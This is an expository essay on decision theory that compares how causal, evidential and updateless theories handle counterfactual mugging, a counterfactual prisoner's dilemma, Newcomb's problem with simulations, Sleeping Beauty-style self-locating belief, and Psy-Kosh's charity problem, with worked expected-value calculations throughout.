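Refusing is $100 better in both columns. The payoffs have the order that defines a prisoner's dilemma, with paying as cooperation and refusing as defection. *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* sets out this order for a single player. The two players here are the agent after heads and the agent after tails, and only one of them ever moves.

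A follower of CDT refuses after either result and ends with nothing. CDT's defenders can say that this counts against the theory no more than mutual defection does in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. When two people defect, both would have been better off cooperating, but it doesn't follow that either of them chose wrongly. Schwarz makes a similar point about sequences of choices in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*. He argues that an agent directly controls only its present act and should treat its future acts like someone else's. This defence applies at least as well to the two branches, since an agent that has seen heads has even less control over what it would have done after tails than over what it will do tomorrow.

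A follower of EDT can pay in this game even though it refuses in Nesov's. It is certain that the coin landed heads, having updated on that result, but it may not know what Omega predicted it would do after tails. If it tends to treat the two results alike, paying after heads is evidence that Omega predicted it would pay after tails. Let c be the probability that it would pay after tails given that it pays after heads, and d the same probability given that it refuses after heads. The expected value of paying is c × $10,000 − $100 and that of refusing is d × $10,000, so it pays if c exceeds d by more than 0.01.

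Forum writers disagreed about a similar case in 2010, in the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging: Alien Abduction Edition*. One imagined a prisoner's dilemma against the version of you that saw the other side of the coin, where Omega knows what that version would have chosen. Another replied that Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory would defect because cooperating could not improve its real situation, which is also why it doesn't pay the mugger. The commenter withdrew this after someone pointed out that the output of the agent's decision procedure also determines what the counterfactual agent does, and therefore what Omega actually predicted. Someone else thought the theory would cooperate only if someone writes that dependence into the problem by hand. Nobody produced a diagram on which the theory would pay in the original mugging without also changing what the agent cares about.

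### Whether the conclusion carries back to the original mugging

Leong thinks the game undermines the view that an agent should care only about its own branch. He concludes that we should evaluate policies rather than individual acts. In his view, once someone accepts this, the symmetry of a fair coin makes paying in the original mugging the natural choice.

Leong's argument assumes that an agent that updates gets nothing, but an agent that follows EDT may update and still get $9,900. Leong replied that the agent sees something different in each branch, so its two acts need not match. A critic answered that the result of the toss doesn't affect how the agent decides, just as the colour of the surrounding walls wouldn't affect how two identical twins decide.

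Whether a theory links the two acts can depend on how it is formulated. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* describes a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and its exact copy. One learns that it is the guard and the other that it is the inmate, and the guard's payoff is one point higher in every outcome. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, the guard asks what would follow if its decision procedure gave a certain output for the guard's observations. The inmate's act is the output for different observations, so according to the post the guard treats it as independent and defects. The inmate reasons the same way, so the guard gets 0 points and the inmate −1, instead of the 4 and 3 they would get by cooperating. A reader pointed to a footnote in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, and the post now notes that the problem need not affect the version of FDT they prefer. If the procedure returns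 a whole policy, both copies cooperate.

Leong came to accept his critic's point about the linked acts, and suggested charging $200 instead of $100 after tails. The agent could then no longer infer from symmetry alone that it would do the same after both results. This weakens the link but doesn't remove it, since an agent willing to give up $100 for a chance of $10,000 will probably give up $200 as well. A follower of EDT needs a difference of only 0.02 between the two probabilities to pay the $200.

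The game also gives less support to evaluating policies than Leong suggests. An agent that has seen heads could score all four policies by what they yield after heads. The best is to pay on tails only, which yields $10,000, so the agent refuses. After tails it would choose to pay on heads only, so it would refuse again. Omega predicts both refusals and pays nothing. One reader insisted that an agent could refuse now and still get the $10,000 by being someone who would have paid on the other result. Leong answered that an agent that updates after one result will also update after the other.

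Conversely, an agent can evaluate one instruction at a time and still pay on both, as long as it weights the payoffs in both branches by their prior odds. Each instruction is then worth $4,950, whatever the other one is. This agent therefore pays because it uses the prior odds, and critics of paying in the original mugging reject using them.

Agents can therefore pay in the new game for different reasons, and those reasons lead to different choices if Omega lowers the prize in one branch. Suppose Omega still offers $10,000 after heads but only R dollars after tails, and the coin lands tails. An agent that updates, and regards its two acts as perfectly linked, pays only if R is above $100. If R is zero, it is in the position of Nesov's agent, with nothing to gain in its own branch. Under the prior rule, paying after tails is worth $4,950 at any value of R, because the gain comes from the prize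 after heads.

An agent that cares a little about the branch that did not happen also treats the two games alike. If it values a dollar in that branch at a fraction w of a dollar in its own, and sees no link between its acts, it pays in either game when w is above 0.01.

Leong conceded that paying in the new game doesn't commit anyone to paying in the old one, but he thought the new game was a counterexample to a principle behind refusal, that whatever an agent knows before deciding must hold in every scenario it compares. But an agent that pays because its acts are linked can follow this principle, because the coin lands heads in every scenario it compares and only Omega's prediction varies. Leong granted that the principle leads to refusal only if the agent also treats its two instructions as independent. An agent that does both loses $9,900, but a critic of paying in Nesov's case can stop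 treating the instructions as independent and still update.

### All-upside and mixed-upside cases

Abram Demski, a decision theorist, had already distinguished two kinds of problem in *Two Types of Updatelessness*. In an *all-upside* case, not updating raises the agent's expected value in the situation it is in. In a *mixed-upside* case, the gains go to other possible selves, which the agent no longer believes are real when it decides. The wiki classes Newcomb's problem as all-upside and counterfactual mugging as mixed-upside. By Demski's distinction, the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma is all-upside, at least when comparing an agent that always pays with one that never does.

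A reader objected that the gains go to different possible selves in both kinds of case. The reader saw a different distinction: Nesov's agent still exists after tails whatever it does, while in some all-upside problems, nobody would ever have been in the agent's situation if the agent had acted differently. Demski agreed and restated the distinction in terms of commitments, which rule out some possible worlds. Ruling them out is definitely an improvement in an all-upside case, but a gamble in a mixed-upside case.

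Justifying paying takes fewer assumptions in the new game than in counterfactual mugging. In the new game, always paying yields $9,900 in each branch and never paying yields nothing, so always paying is better whatever the odds on the coin, and nobody has to weigh a loss in one branch against a gain in the other. In counterfactual mugging, a defender of paying has to supply a prior, justify using it after the toss, and say how much a dollar in one branch is worth in the other. Demski writes that the claim of higher expected value in such cases "depends entirely on one's prior".

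One reader thought that choosing by policy needs no special defence because it follows from Savage's theorem. The theorem shows that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if maximising expected utility, and the reader argued that it applies to whole strategies as well as single acts. But the theorem doesn't determine which prior the agent should have, or whether the agent should keep using that prior after seeing the coin.

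Demski thinks a theory could handle all-upside cases without handling mixed-upside ones, and gives asymptotic decision theory, an earlier proposal, as an example. He thinks the reverse is unlikely. He suggests that an agent might use one method with firm guarantees for all-upside cases and another with weaker guarantees for the rest. A commenter replied that an agent that can rewrite itself before a mugging won't keep a theory that handles only all-upside cases for long, because it will make itself a payer.

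The new game is all-upside only in the sense that always paying beats never paying at any odds. Always paying is not always the best of the four policies. Suppose the coin lands heads once in 1,000 tosses. Always paying is still worth $9,900, but paying on heads only is worth 0.999 × $10,000 − 0.001 × $100, or $9,989.90. Under the prior rule, an agent that sees tails should then refuse. Compared with never paying, paying on heads only gains $10,000 after tails and loses $100 after heads, so the choice between those two policies is mixed-upside. Paying on both is the best policy only if the probability of heads is between about 0.0099 and 0.9901. The lower limit is the same as the threshold for paying in Nesov's problem, because the instruction for tails has the same costs and benefits in both games.

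Another argument by cousin_it adds a side bet to the original mugging to try to make payers gain whichever way the coin lands. Before the toss, the agent can bet on Omega's coin at even odds. A payer bets $5,050 on tails. After heads it receives $10,000 from Omega and loses the bet, and after tails it wins the bet and pays Omega $100, so it ends with $4,950 either way. A refuser that makes no bet ends with nothing. If the refuser does bet, the payer can adjust its own bet by the same amount and stay $4,950 ahead in both branches. The refuser can't do the same to the payer, because bets at even odds only move money between the branches, so a payer's two results always add up to $9,900 and a refuser's to zero.

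Leong objected that Nesov's agent hears nothing about the game before the toss, and that an agent that had heard of it could precommit. The payer would also have to know Omega's terms in advance to choose the right stake. If it first hears of them after the coin lands tails, it has no winning bet to cover the $100.

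## When the agent asked may itself be the simulation

In every case so far, an agent that hears "tails" from Omega knows that the coin landed tails. It may not know this if Omega predicts by simulation. Suppose that whenever the coin lands heads, Omega runs a copy of the agent, tells it that the coin landed tails, asks it for $100 and records the answer. The real agent then hears "tails" when the coin lands tails, and the copy hears it when the coin lands heads. If the agent can't tell from its surroundings which of the two it is, it can't infer from hearing "tails" that the coin landed tails.

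An agent in this position may be able to pay and still update. It updates on what it has learned, which is only that it heard the word "tails". To choose, it needs a *self-locating belief*, a belief about which of several agents, copies or moments one is.

The idea is older than Nesov's mugging, and people first applied it to Newcomb's problem. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) credits it to a 2005 blog post by Scott Aaronson, a 2006 paper by Radford Neal and work by Jessica Taylor from 2016, among others. A mathematics student who had found none of these reinvented it in the forum post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*. Neal replied in the comments that he had discussed it in his paper's section on the dangers of fantastic assumptions.

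### A causal reason to take one box

A follower of CDT takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem because its choice can't change what the predictor has already done. But a simulation chooses before the predictor fills the box, so its choice does affect the contents. Suppose the agent gives probability ½ to being the simulation and wants the real agent to end up with as much money as possible. If it is the simulation, taking one box puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If it is the real agent, taking one box costs it the $1,000 in the transparent one. One-boxing is therefore better by

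½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

The agent doesn't need to think it is as likely as not to be a simulation. Any credence above 1/1,001 is enough.

*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* reaches the same conclusion with a longer argument. A simulation doesn't know what the real agent will do, and the real agent doesn't know what the simulation did, so the post has each treat the other's two options as equally likely. One-boxing is then worth $750,250 and two-boxing $250,750. The difference is again $499,500, and it would be the same whatever probabilities they assigned to each other's options.

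Some commenters thought the argument relied on backward causation, which CDT doesn't allow. The post's author answered with a timeline. Omega scans the agent, runs the simulation, sees what it chooses, fills the box or leaves it empty, and only then approaches the real agent. Every influence runs forward in time. Neal added that we can treat the simulation and the real agent as two people making two decisions. An agent who doesn't know which of the two it is resembles someone who knows from family lore that they descend from a famous person, but not whether they are the grandchild or the great-grandchild. Nobody thinks this kind of ignorance is a problem for CDT.

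FDT also recommends taking one box, but on the grounds that the agent's decision determines both the prediction and the real act. In the argument considered here, the agent affects only one of them and is unsure which.

### Thirding, halving and the mugging

How likely the agent is to be the simulation is a case of a more general question, which philosophers discuss through a puzzle called Sleeping Beauty. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget the first waking before the second. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

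*Thirding* gives the answer ⅓, because over many repetitions only a third of her wakings would follow heads. *Halving* gives the answer ½, because she knew she would wake at least once either way and so has learned nothing about the coin. More generally, thirding gives a branch more weight the more copies in one's situation it holds, whereas halving divides each branch's probability among those copies, however many there are.

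In the mugging with one simulation after heads, each branch contains exactly one agent that hears "tails", so thirding gives heads a credence of ½. If the agent is the simulation, paying brings the real agent $10,000, and if it is the real agent, paying costs $100. An agent that has updated on everything it knows therefore still pays, because paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, the same as its value under the prior.

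Halving gives the same result if the agent considers only those who hear "tails". But some halvers also count people whose evidence differs from their own. After heads, there is also the real agent, whom Omega never asks for anything. On this way of counting, someone in the heads branch has only a ½ chance of being the one who hears "tails", while in the tails branch the only person there is certain to hear it. The credence in heads is then

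(½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × 1) = ⅓

| Rule | Credence in heads | Value of paying | Break-even prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prior | ½ | $4,950 | $100 |
| CDT with thirding | ½ | $4,950 | $100 |
| CDT with halving, counting only those who hear "tails" | ½ | $4,950 | $100 |
| CDT with halving, counting the unasked agent too | ⅓ | about $3,267 | $200 |

At Nesov's stakes, all four rules recommend paying. They disagree only if Omega offers between $100 and $200. In that range, the last rule recommends refusing, even though paying has the higher expected value under the prior.

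Cooper and colleagues call this last kind of halving *single halving*, and trace it to David Lewis's 2001 reply to Adam Elga, who had argued for thirding. Under single halving, the agent's credence depends on whom it counts. If nine onlookers exist in both branches and the agent counts them too, its credence in heads rises to 10/21 and the break-even prize falls to $110. The rule also has an odd consequence for Beauty if the researchers toss the coin only after her first waking. When she learns that this is the first waking, she should give heads a credence of ⅔, although nobody has tossed the coin yet.

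The other kind of halving also goes wrong if Omega makes its prediction before the toss, and so runs the simulation in both branches. After heads, only the simulation hears "tails", while after tails both the simulation and the real agent do. A halver gives ½ to heads and ¼ to being the real agent after tails. Under CDT, it pays for any prize above $50, because it gives the only case in which paying costs anything half the weight it gives heads. By the prior probabilities, paying for a $60 prize loses $20 on average. A thirder gives each of the three situations ⅓, so its break-even prize stays at $100.

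### Why CDT goes with thirding

The difference between the rules is clearer when the predictor is less reliable. Cooper and colleagues describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor fills the opaque box with probability 0.75 if the agent takes one box and 0.25 if it takes both. Under the prior, one-boxing has an expected value of $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000.

They model this predictor as tossing its own coin. After heads, it fills the box or leaves it empty at random. After tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. The agent makes one choice in the heads branch and two in the tails branch, just as Beauty wakes once after heads and twice after tails. The agent's chance of being the simulation is ¼ under halving and ⅓ under thirding.

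Both rules favour one-boxing when the prize is a million dollars, but they differ on the smallest prize for which the agent should take one box.

| Theory and rule | Takes one box if the prize is above |
|---|---|
| The prior rule | $2,000 |
| CDT with thirding | $2,000 |
| CDT with halving | $3,000 |
| EDT with halving | $2,000 |
| EDT with thirding | $1,500 |

A follower of CDT considers the effect of one copy's choice at a time, so it needs to give extra weight to a branch that contains two copies, which thirding does. A follower of EDT already treats its choice as evidence about what every copy does, so thirding would make it count the second copy twice. The choice between thirding and halving therefore can't be separated from the choice of decision theory. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* mentions that both mismatched pairs, CDT with halving and EDT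 with thirding, are open to *Dutch books*, which are sets of bets that an agent accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss.

The agreement between CDT with thirding and the prior rule follows from a theorem that Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1997. It uses a general form of thirding. Let N(s) be the expected number of times that the agent finds itself in situation s, given its policy, and let N be the total over all the situations it can't tell apart. *Generalised thirding* gives situation s the credence

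P(s) = N(s) / N

The theorem also requires a version of CDT that accounts for what the agent expects to do elsewhere. A policy is *ratifiable* if an agent that expects to follow it everywhere else can't do better by departing from it here. In problems where nothing depends on the agent's policy except exact copies of the agent, every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable under CDT with generalised thirding.

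The proof considers a small change of policy. Suppose that each time the agent chooses, it switches to act a with a tiny probability ε and otherwise does what it would have done. Two switches in one run have a probability of about ε², which is small enough to ignore. Write G(s, a) for what a single switch gains in situation s if everything else stays the same. By the prior, the new policy then gains about

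ε × Σₛ N(s) × G(s, a) = ε × N × Σₛ P(s) × G(s, a)

The last sum is the gain from act a as CDT with thirding calculates it. The two calculations differ only by the positive factor ε × N, so their results have the same sign. If the policy is the best one by the prior, no small change can improve it, so the sum is never positive and the agent has no reason to depart from its policy.

If Omega simulates the agent only after heads in the mugging, N is ½ + ½ = 1, so both calculations give $4,950. If Omega simulates the agent in both branches, N is 1.5 and the thirder's figure is $3,300. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect simulator, N is 2, so the thirder's figure is $499,500, half of one-boxing's $999,000 advantage under the prior.

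Taylor proved a similar theorem in 2016 for problems in which the agent may make different observations at different points but remembers none of the earlier ones. Every policy that UDT can recommend in such a problem is also one that a follower of CDT with thirding beliefs can consistently follow. The theorem covers Newcomb's problem and the mugging, provided that Omega predicts by running a copy of the agent. (A puzzle about a program drawn at random looks at first like a counterexample.)

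### A losing policy that no copy wants to leave

The theorems show that the best policy is always ratifiable, but some ratifiable policies may be far from the best. Suppose Omega asks the agent for $101 if a coin lands tails. If it lands heads, Omega runs two simulations of the agent, tells each that the coin landed tails, and gives the real agent $100 if both pay. An agent that always pays loses $101 half the time and gains $100 half the time, so it loses $0.50 on average, while an agent that never pays breaks even.

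Now consider a thirder that follows CDT and expects all its copies to pay. It gives ⅓ to being the real agent and ⅔ to being one of the simulations. If it is a simulation, the other one is going to pay, so the $100 depends on its own answer. Paying is worth

⅔ × $100 − ⅓ × $101 = $33

Every copy that reasons this way therefore pays, and the real agent loses money on average. Each simulation is right that its own refusal would cost the real agent $100. The copies would do better only if they all refused, and no copy can bring that about by itself.

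If the agent expects its copies to refuse, it refuses too, because paying would achieve nothing if it is a simulation and would cost $101 if it is real. So paying and refusing are both ratifiable. The agent could also pay with probability p. If the copies randomise independently, the expected value of this policy under the prior is 50p² − 50.5p dollars, which is lowest at p = 0.505. At that probability the thirder is indifferent between paying and refusing, so it has no reason to change, even though it loses $12.75 on average, more than at any other value of p.

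The problem can also arise without simulation. A driver's route has two junctions that look the same, and at either one she can't remember whether she has already passed the other. Leaving the road at the first junction is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2. If she expects always to leave, she concludes that she must be at the first junction, since she would never reach the second. If she drove on now, she would expect to leave at the second junction and get 0. She therefore leaves and gets 1, although always driving on would give her 2.

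CDT with thirding allows the best policy in these cases but doesn't require it. An agent could select that policy by comparing all the ratifiable policies and adopting the one with the highest expected value by the prior, but then the prior would determine the choice, which updating was supposed to do. An agent that uses EDT with halving has less trouble with the two simulations. It keeps the coin's probability at ½ and treats both simulations as choosing alike, so it calculates that paying loses $0.50 and refuses. This approach is harder to apply when copies receive different evidence.

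### Forecasts that simulations can reproduce

Real predictors may respond to an agent in more complicated ways than copying its choice. Cooper and colleagues ask when we can replace such a predictor with one that runs simulations, without changing how the predictor's behaviour depends on the agent's policy. If we can, the theorem about copies applies.

Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora. The police wake Theodora twice, with a drug that prevents new memories, and she counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 5 if only she defects, 0 if only she cooperates and 2 if both defect. She believes that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate at each waking with probability

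F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Theodora would behave exactly as this formula describes if she ran three simulations of Dorothea at each waking, did what the majority did with probability 5/6, and did the opposite otherwise. Dorothea can therefore reason as if there were six simulations and one real Dorothea, even though nothing about the formula suggests simulation. As a thirder, she assigns probability 6/7 to being a simulation.

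Her best policy by the prior is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88, and this is ratifiable, as the theorem requires. The only other ratifiable policies are always defecting and cooperating with a probability of about 0.36, the latter of which is the worst policy she could adopt.

A fixed number of simulations can match the dependence exactly only if it is a polynomial in the probabilities of the agent's acts that can be written without negative coefficients. Some simple formulas can't be matched this way. Suppose a predictor acts with probability 4p(1 − p), which is 0 if the agent never pays and 1 if it pays half the time. A predictor that sees only refusals in its simulations must not act, since the agent may be one that never pays. But an agent that pays half the time will sometimes refuse in every simulation, however many the predictor runs, so the predictor will sometimes fail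 to act when the formula requires it to act with certainty.

If the dependence is at least continuous, simulations can approximate it as closely as one likes. The predictor runs a large number of them, estimates p as the proportion that pay, and applies the formula to that estimate. Cooper and colleagues prove that as the approximation improves, the best policies in the approximate problems approach those in the original.

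They apply this to a second version of the twins, in which a drug makes Dorothea choose at random with probability 0.2, and Theodora's probability of cooperating at each waking is the square root of 0.8p + 0.1. Dorothea's best policy is always to cooperate, and this is also the only ratifiable policy if Theodora runs enough simulations at each waking. But the beliefs that support it are strange. If Theodora runs n simulations each time, Dorothea's credence that she is herself is only 1/(2n + 1), which shrinks towards zero as n grows and the approximation improves.

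Such large numbers are unnecessary if the dependence is differentiable, meaning that it has a well-defined rate of change at every point. The theorem's proof considers only small changes of policy, so the simulations need to reproduce only the effects of small departures from the policy the agent expects to follow. In the second version of the twins, one simulation at each waking is enough. Dorothea then assigns probability ⅓ to being herself and ⅔ to being one of the simulations, and always cooperating is ratifiable.

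### Thirding without simulations

Cooper and colleagues also propose a version that does not rely on simulations, which they call *generalised generalised thirding*. The agent gives some credence to being any part of the world whose behaviour depends on its policy, including a forecast in a predictor's mind. It weights each part by how strongly that part responds to changes in the policy. It also allows that, if it is one of these parts, its act may come out as something different or less certain.

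With the 75% accurate predictor, switching from two-boxing to one-boxing raises the probability of a full box from 0.25 to 0.75. Suppose the agent gives the forecast the same weight as its real self, and so has a credence of ½ in being the forecast. If it is the forecast, choosing one box raises the chance of a full box by ½. If it is the real self, choosing one box loses $1,000. One-boxing is then better by ½ × ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $249,500, and the break-even prize is $2,000, the same as under the prior.

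They prove that if the dependence is differentiable, every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable under CDT with these beliefs. Here "optimal" means optimal in the evidential sense, where the agent's policy counts as evidence about what the predictor did.

To justify the method, they suggest that whether an agent identifies with something should depend only on how that thing behaves. If a forecast is certain to match the agent's choice, perhaps the agent should treat it as an exact copy. But the method permits infinitely many weights for any problem, so it does not determine how confident the agent should be that it is the forecast. In the second version of the twins, one choice of weights gives Dorothea a credence of ⅙ in being herself, while the method with one simulation at each waking gave ⅓. Both support cooperation. Ordinary beliefs about where one is don't have this freedom. It is hard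 to see what Dorothea would be right or wrong about when she chooses between ⅙ and ⅓, and the numbers look more like a device for reproducing the prior rule's verdict than like beliefs about where she is.

No choice of weights helps if a small change in the agent's probabilities can abruptly change what the predictor does. Cooper and colleagues imagine a predictor who gives the agent a bottle of wine and has poisoned it if the agent would drink with any probability above zero. Drinking good wine is worth 1, not drinking is worth 0, and drinking poisoned wine is worth −100. The best policy is never to drink. But an agent that expects to follow this policy knows that the wine is good. If it is the real agent, it would gain 1 by drinking. If it is the simulation, its choice makes no difference, because the real agent won't drink. So it prefers to drink as long as it gives any credence to being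 the real agent.

The result holds for any theory of self-locating belief that meets two conditions. First, if an exact copy of the agent may exist, the agent must give some credence to being that copy and think that its choice affects what the copy does. Second, the agent must give no credence to situations that can't arise under its policy. Both conditions are hard to reject. A defender of updating could deny that such jumps occur by arguing that no real predictor can distinguish a probability of zero from one in a trillion.

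A second requirement is that the copies randomise independently. Suppose the agent may pay $1 for one of two boxes. Omega simulates the agent and puts $3 in the box that the simulation doesn't buy, or in a random box if the simulation buys neither. If the simulation and the real agent always make the same choice, any box the agent buys is empty, so the best policy is to buy neither. But an agent that expects its simulation to buy neither thinks each box has an even chance of holding $3. It therefore expects to gain $0.50 by buying one, so the best policy isn't ratifiable.

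### Whether the simulation would pay

Even when the mathematics works, the agent needs a reason to pay if it is the simulation. The $10,000 goes to someone else, and Omega may switch the simulation off as soon as it answers, so a simulation that wants money only for itself has no reason to pay. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* simply assumes that a simulation would try to benefit the real agent, and acknowledges that the argument may fail at this step.

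The assumption is easy to grant for some agents. An agent that wants to fund a hospital, for example, will want the hospital to get the money whether or not the agent is the simulation. A selfish agent might reason that the simulation shares its memories and character, so benefiting the real agent benefits itself. But people who accept this reasoning may still object to dying so that a perfect copy of them can collect a prize.

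If a simulation values the real agent's dollar at a fraction w of its own and doesn't mind losing simulated money, CDT with thirding recommends paying at Nesov's stakes when w is above 0.01, so a little concern for the real agent is enough. The threshold is the same for an agent that cares about a branch that did not happen. But concern for the real agent is easier to have, because if the agent asked is the simulation, the coin really did land heads, and the person who stands to gain $10,000 exists.

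Omega can also use a simulation that doesn't share the real agent's goals. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* describes an agent that wants to make paperclips. Omega could learn how the agent's decision procedure responds to the mugging by running the same procedure with a desire for staplers instead. Neither version would then care about helping the other. If the real agent knows that Omega uses this method, it can infer from its own desire for paperclips that it isn't the simulation.

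The post presents this mainly as a problem for CDT. That is right for Newcomb's problem, since a follower of EDT takes one box even without simulations. But in the mugging, a follower of EDT that knows from its goals that it is real also knows that the coin landed tails, so it refuses to pay too.

There may also be no simulation detailed enough to be mistaken for the agent. Simulating a very capable agent would take a lot of computation, and according to the post, a coarse version would probably give different answers from the full one. An agent that could tell the difference from the inside would know it was real.

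### Predicting without simulating

Omega might predict without running a simulation. A programmer can often tell what a program will return without running it, and a good judge of character can predict what people will do without copying them. If Omega works like this, an agent that hears "tails" has no reason to doubt that the coin landed tails, and a follower of CDT or EDT refuses. Yet Omega's accuracy and the payoffs are the same as before, so anyone who thinks only these matter will find it strange for the right answer to depend on Omega's method.

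*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* argues that a reliable predictor is almost certainly a reliable simulator. If the predictor couldn't reproduce some process in the agent's mind, the agent could base its choice on that process and defeat the prediction. People who try to choose at random, for example, draw on so much of their brain activity that a predictor might have to simulate most of the brain to predict their choice. This argument is reasonable for agents that try to be unpredictable, but weaker for an agent whose choice is easy to foresee, as is usual in these problems.

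An agent may have a good reason to pay even if it is unsure whether Omega uses simulations. Let r be the probability that Omega does, and suppose that it would run one only after heads. Under CDT with thirding, paying is better when r × $10,000 exceeds $100, which means r must be above 1%. The agent will refuse if it learns that Omega never simulates anyone. In Newcomb's problem, the corresponding threshold is 0.1%.

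For a follower of EDT, it doesn't matter who runs the simulation. Suppose Omega predicts by some other method, but the agent has a friend who will simulate it hearing "tails" if the coin lands heads. The friend has no money and no contact with Omega. On hearing "tails", the agent gives heads a credence of ½. A CDT agent refuses to pay, because paying inside the friend's simulation earns nobody any money. An EDT agent pays, because if the coin landed heads, its paying is evidence that Omega predicted payment and gave the real agent $10,000. The friend changes nothing about Omega's game except what the agent can know about the coin, but this is enough to change the EDT agent's choice.

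### What an honest Omega could tell the agent

Nesov's Omega never lies, yet when it tells a simulation that the coin landed tails, the coin has landed heads. Newcomb's problem has a similar difficulty, because the predictor tells the simulation that it has made its prediction before it has done so. An agent that trusts Omega completely can conclude that it is real and the coin landed tails, because Omega would not lie to a simulation. The possibility of being a simulation then gives the agent no additional reason to pay.

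A predictor that doesn't simulate can avoid this problem, because it can work out how someone would respond to a false statement without making the statement to anyone. But then the agent can't be the predictor's simulation.

Alternatively, Omega could promise honesty only to real people, or word its announcement so that it is true for both listeners: "Either the coin landed tails, or you are a simulation that I am running because it landed heads." The simulation argument then works as intended. A thirder that follows CDT and cares about the real agent's money values paying at $4,950. However, this agent doesn't know how the coin landed. A critic can agree that this agent should pay and still keep the $100 when Omega's announcement leaves no doubt that the coin landed tails.

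## Copies who see different rooms, and groups who choose together

In the mugging with a simulation, everyone Omega asks for money hears the same word, so all the copies have the same evidence. In 2009 Yudkowsky posed a problem in which copies of one agent wake in rooms of different colors, and only some of them choose what happens to all of them. If a coin lands heads, 18 of 20 copies wake in green rooms and 2 in red rooms. If it lands tails, the numbers are reversed. (Yudkowsky's coin was a digit of pi that the agent doesn't know, which doesn't change the calculations here.) The experimenter asks every copy in a green room whether to give $1 to each copy in a green room and take $3 from each copy in a red room. He does it only if they all say yes. The agent cares equally about all its copies.

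After heads, accepting gains the copies 18 × $1 − 2 × $3 = $12. After tails, it loses them 18 × $3 − 2 × $1 = $52. Before the experiment, the policy of accepting is therefore worth

½ × $12 − ½ × $52 = −$20

But a copy that wakes in a green room has evidence for heads, since nine times as many copies see green after heads as after tails. If it updates to a credence of 90% in heads, accepting is worth

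0.9 × $12 − 0.1 × $52 = $5.60

Every copy in a green room now wants to accept a deal that the agent wanted them all to refuse.

Unlike Nesov's agent, which knows that its coin landed tails, a copy in a green room doesn't know how the coin landed, so it can't dismiss either result as one that didn't happen. Both rules count the $52 loss and differ only in whether they give it a weight of 10% or 50%.

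Yudkowsky at first suspected that the sum counted the green-room copies twice, once in the probability and once in the winnings. He then found the same conflict for an agent that cares only about paperclips. Suppose that accepting creates one paperclip after heads and destroys three after tails, however many copies there are. The expected value of accepting is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 paperclips under the posterior and ½ × 1 − ½ × 3 = −1 under the prior.

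One response is to deny that the copy should be 90% confident of heads. Thirding gives 90%, and so does halving if the agent counts all 20 copies, because its chance of being in a green room is 18/20 after heads and 2/20 after tails. A halver who counts only the copies in green rooms stays at 50%, because some copies see green either way, and so refuses. Yudkowsky concluded that agents will not want their future selves to update on evidence about which copy they are. This made him uneasy, because an agent that ignores such evidence may be unable to rule out that it is a Boltzmann brain, a brain formed by random fluctuations, with false memories.

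### Ten people and no copies

A commenter called Psy-Kosh showed that the conflict doesn't depend on copying. In this version, 20 people each draw a marble from a bucket that holds either 18 green and 2 red or the reverse, and everyone who drew green is asked the same question. Yudkowsky agreed that anyone holding a green marble should be 90% confident that the bucket was mostly green. Everyone knows who they are, so this is ordinary updating.

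*Has anyone solved Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem* sets out the version of the problem that is usually discussed, in which ten people want to raise money for a charity. The ten go to separate rooms and the organiser tosses a coin. After heads he makes one person, picked at random, a "decider", and after tails he makes nine people deciders. He tells each person only their own status, then asks each decider to say "yea" or "nay". If all the deciders say yea, he donates $1,000 after tails but $100 after heads. If they all say nay, he donates $700 either way. If they disagree, he donates nothing.

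A person has a 9/10 chance of being picked as a decider if the coin lands tails and a 1/10 chance if it lands heads, so when she learns that she is a decider, her credence in tails rises to 90%. Thirders and halvers agree on this figure because her evidence is that one particular person was picked.

| What a person knows | Expected donation if all deciders say yea | If all say nay |
|---|---|---|
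| Nothing yet | ½ × $1,000 + ½ × $100 = $550 | $700 |
| She is a decider | 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910 | $700 |
| She is not a decider | 0.1 × $1,000 + 0.9 × $100 = $190 | $700 |

If the ten could talk beforehand, they would agree to say nay. But each one who becomes a decider seems to have good reason to say yea. The challenge in the post is to find the mistake in this second line of reasoning, and pointing out that UDT recommends nay does not count as an answer.

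### Where the missing money goes

The last row of the table shows why the $910 figure is misleading. Half the time, a given person is not a decider, and then the coin probably landed heads and someone else is answering. If whoever answers reasons as she would have, the answer is yea and the charity probably gets $100, which makes the expected donation $190. Her two situations are equally likely, so the overall expected donation is ½ × $910 + ½ × $190 = $550. The donation made when she has no vote depends on how people like her answer when they do have one. This kind of dependence between observations stops the prior sum from splitting into separate terms, and it arises here without a predictor because the ten people reason alike.

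A variant from the comments shows that the 90% is sound. Suppose the deciders are given rocks instead of votes, and an outsider opens one door at random and then makes the decision alone. If she sees a rock, she should say yea, for an expected $910. If she doesn't, she should say nay, because yea would bring an expected $190 instead of $700. Her policy is worth ½ × $910 + ½ × $700 = $805, compared with $700 if she ignored the rock. The ten people can't use the evidence this way, because anyone who receives the unfavourable sign has no vote.

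Another commenter argued that the error lies in who is treated as the agent. If the deciders act as a group, the group was certain to exist and to hear that it was deciding. Hearing this gives it no evidence about the coin, so its credence in tails stays at ½, even though each member's is 0.9.

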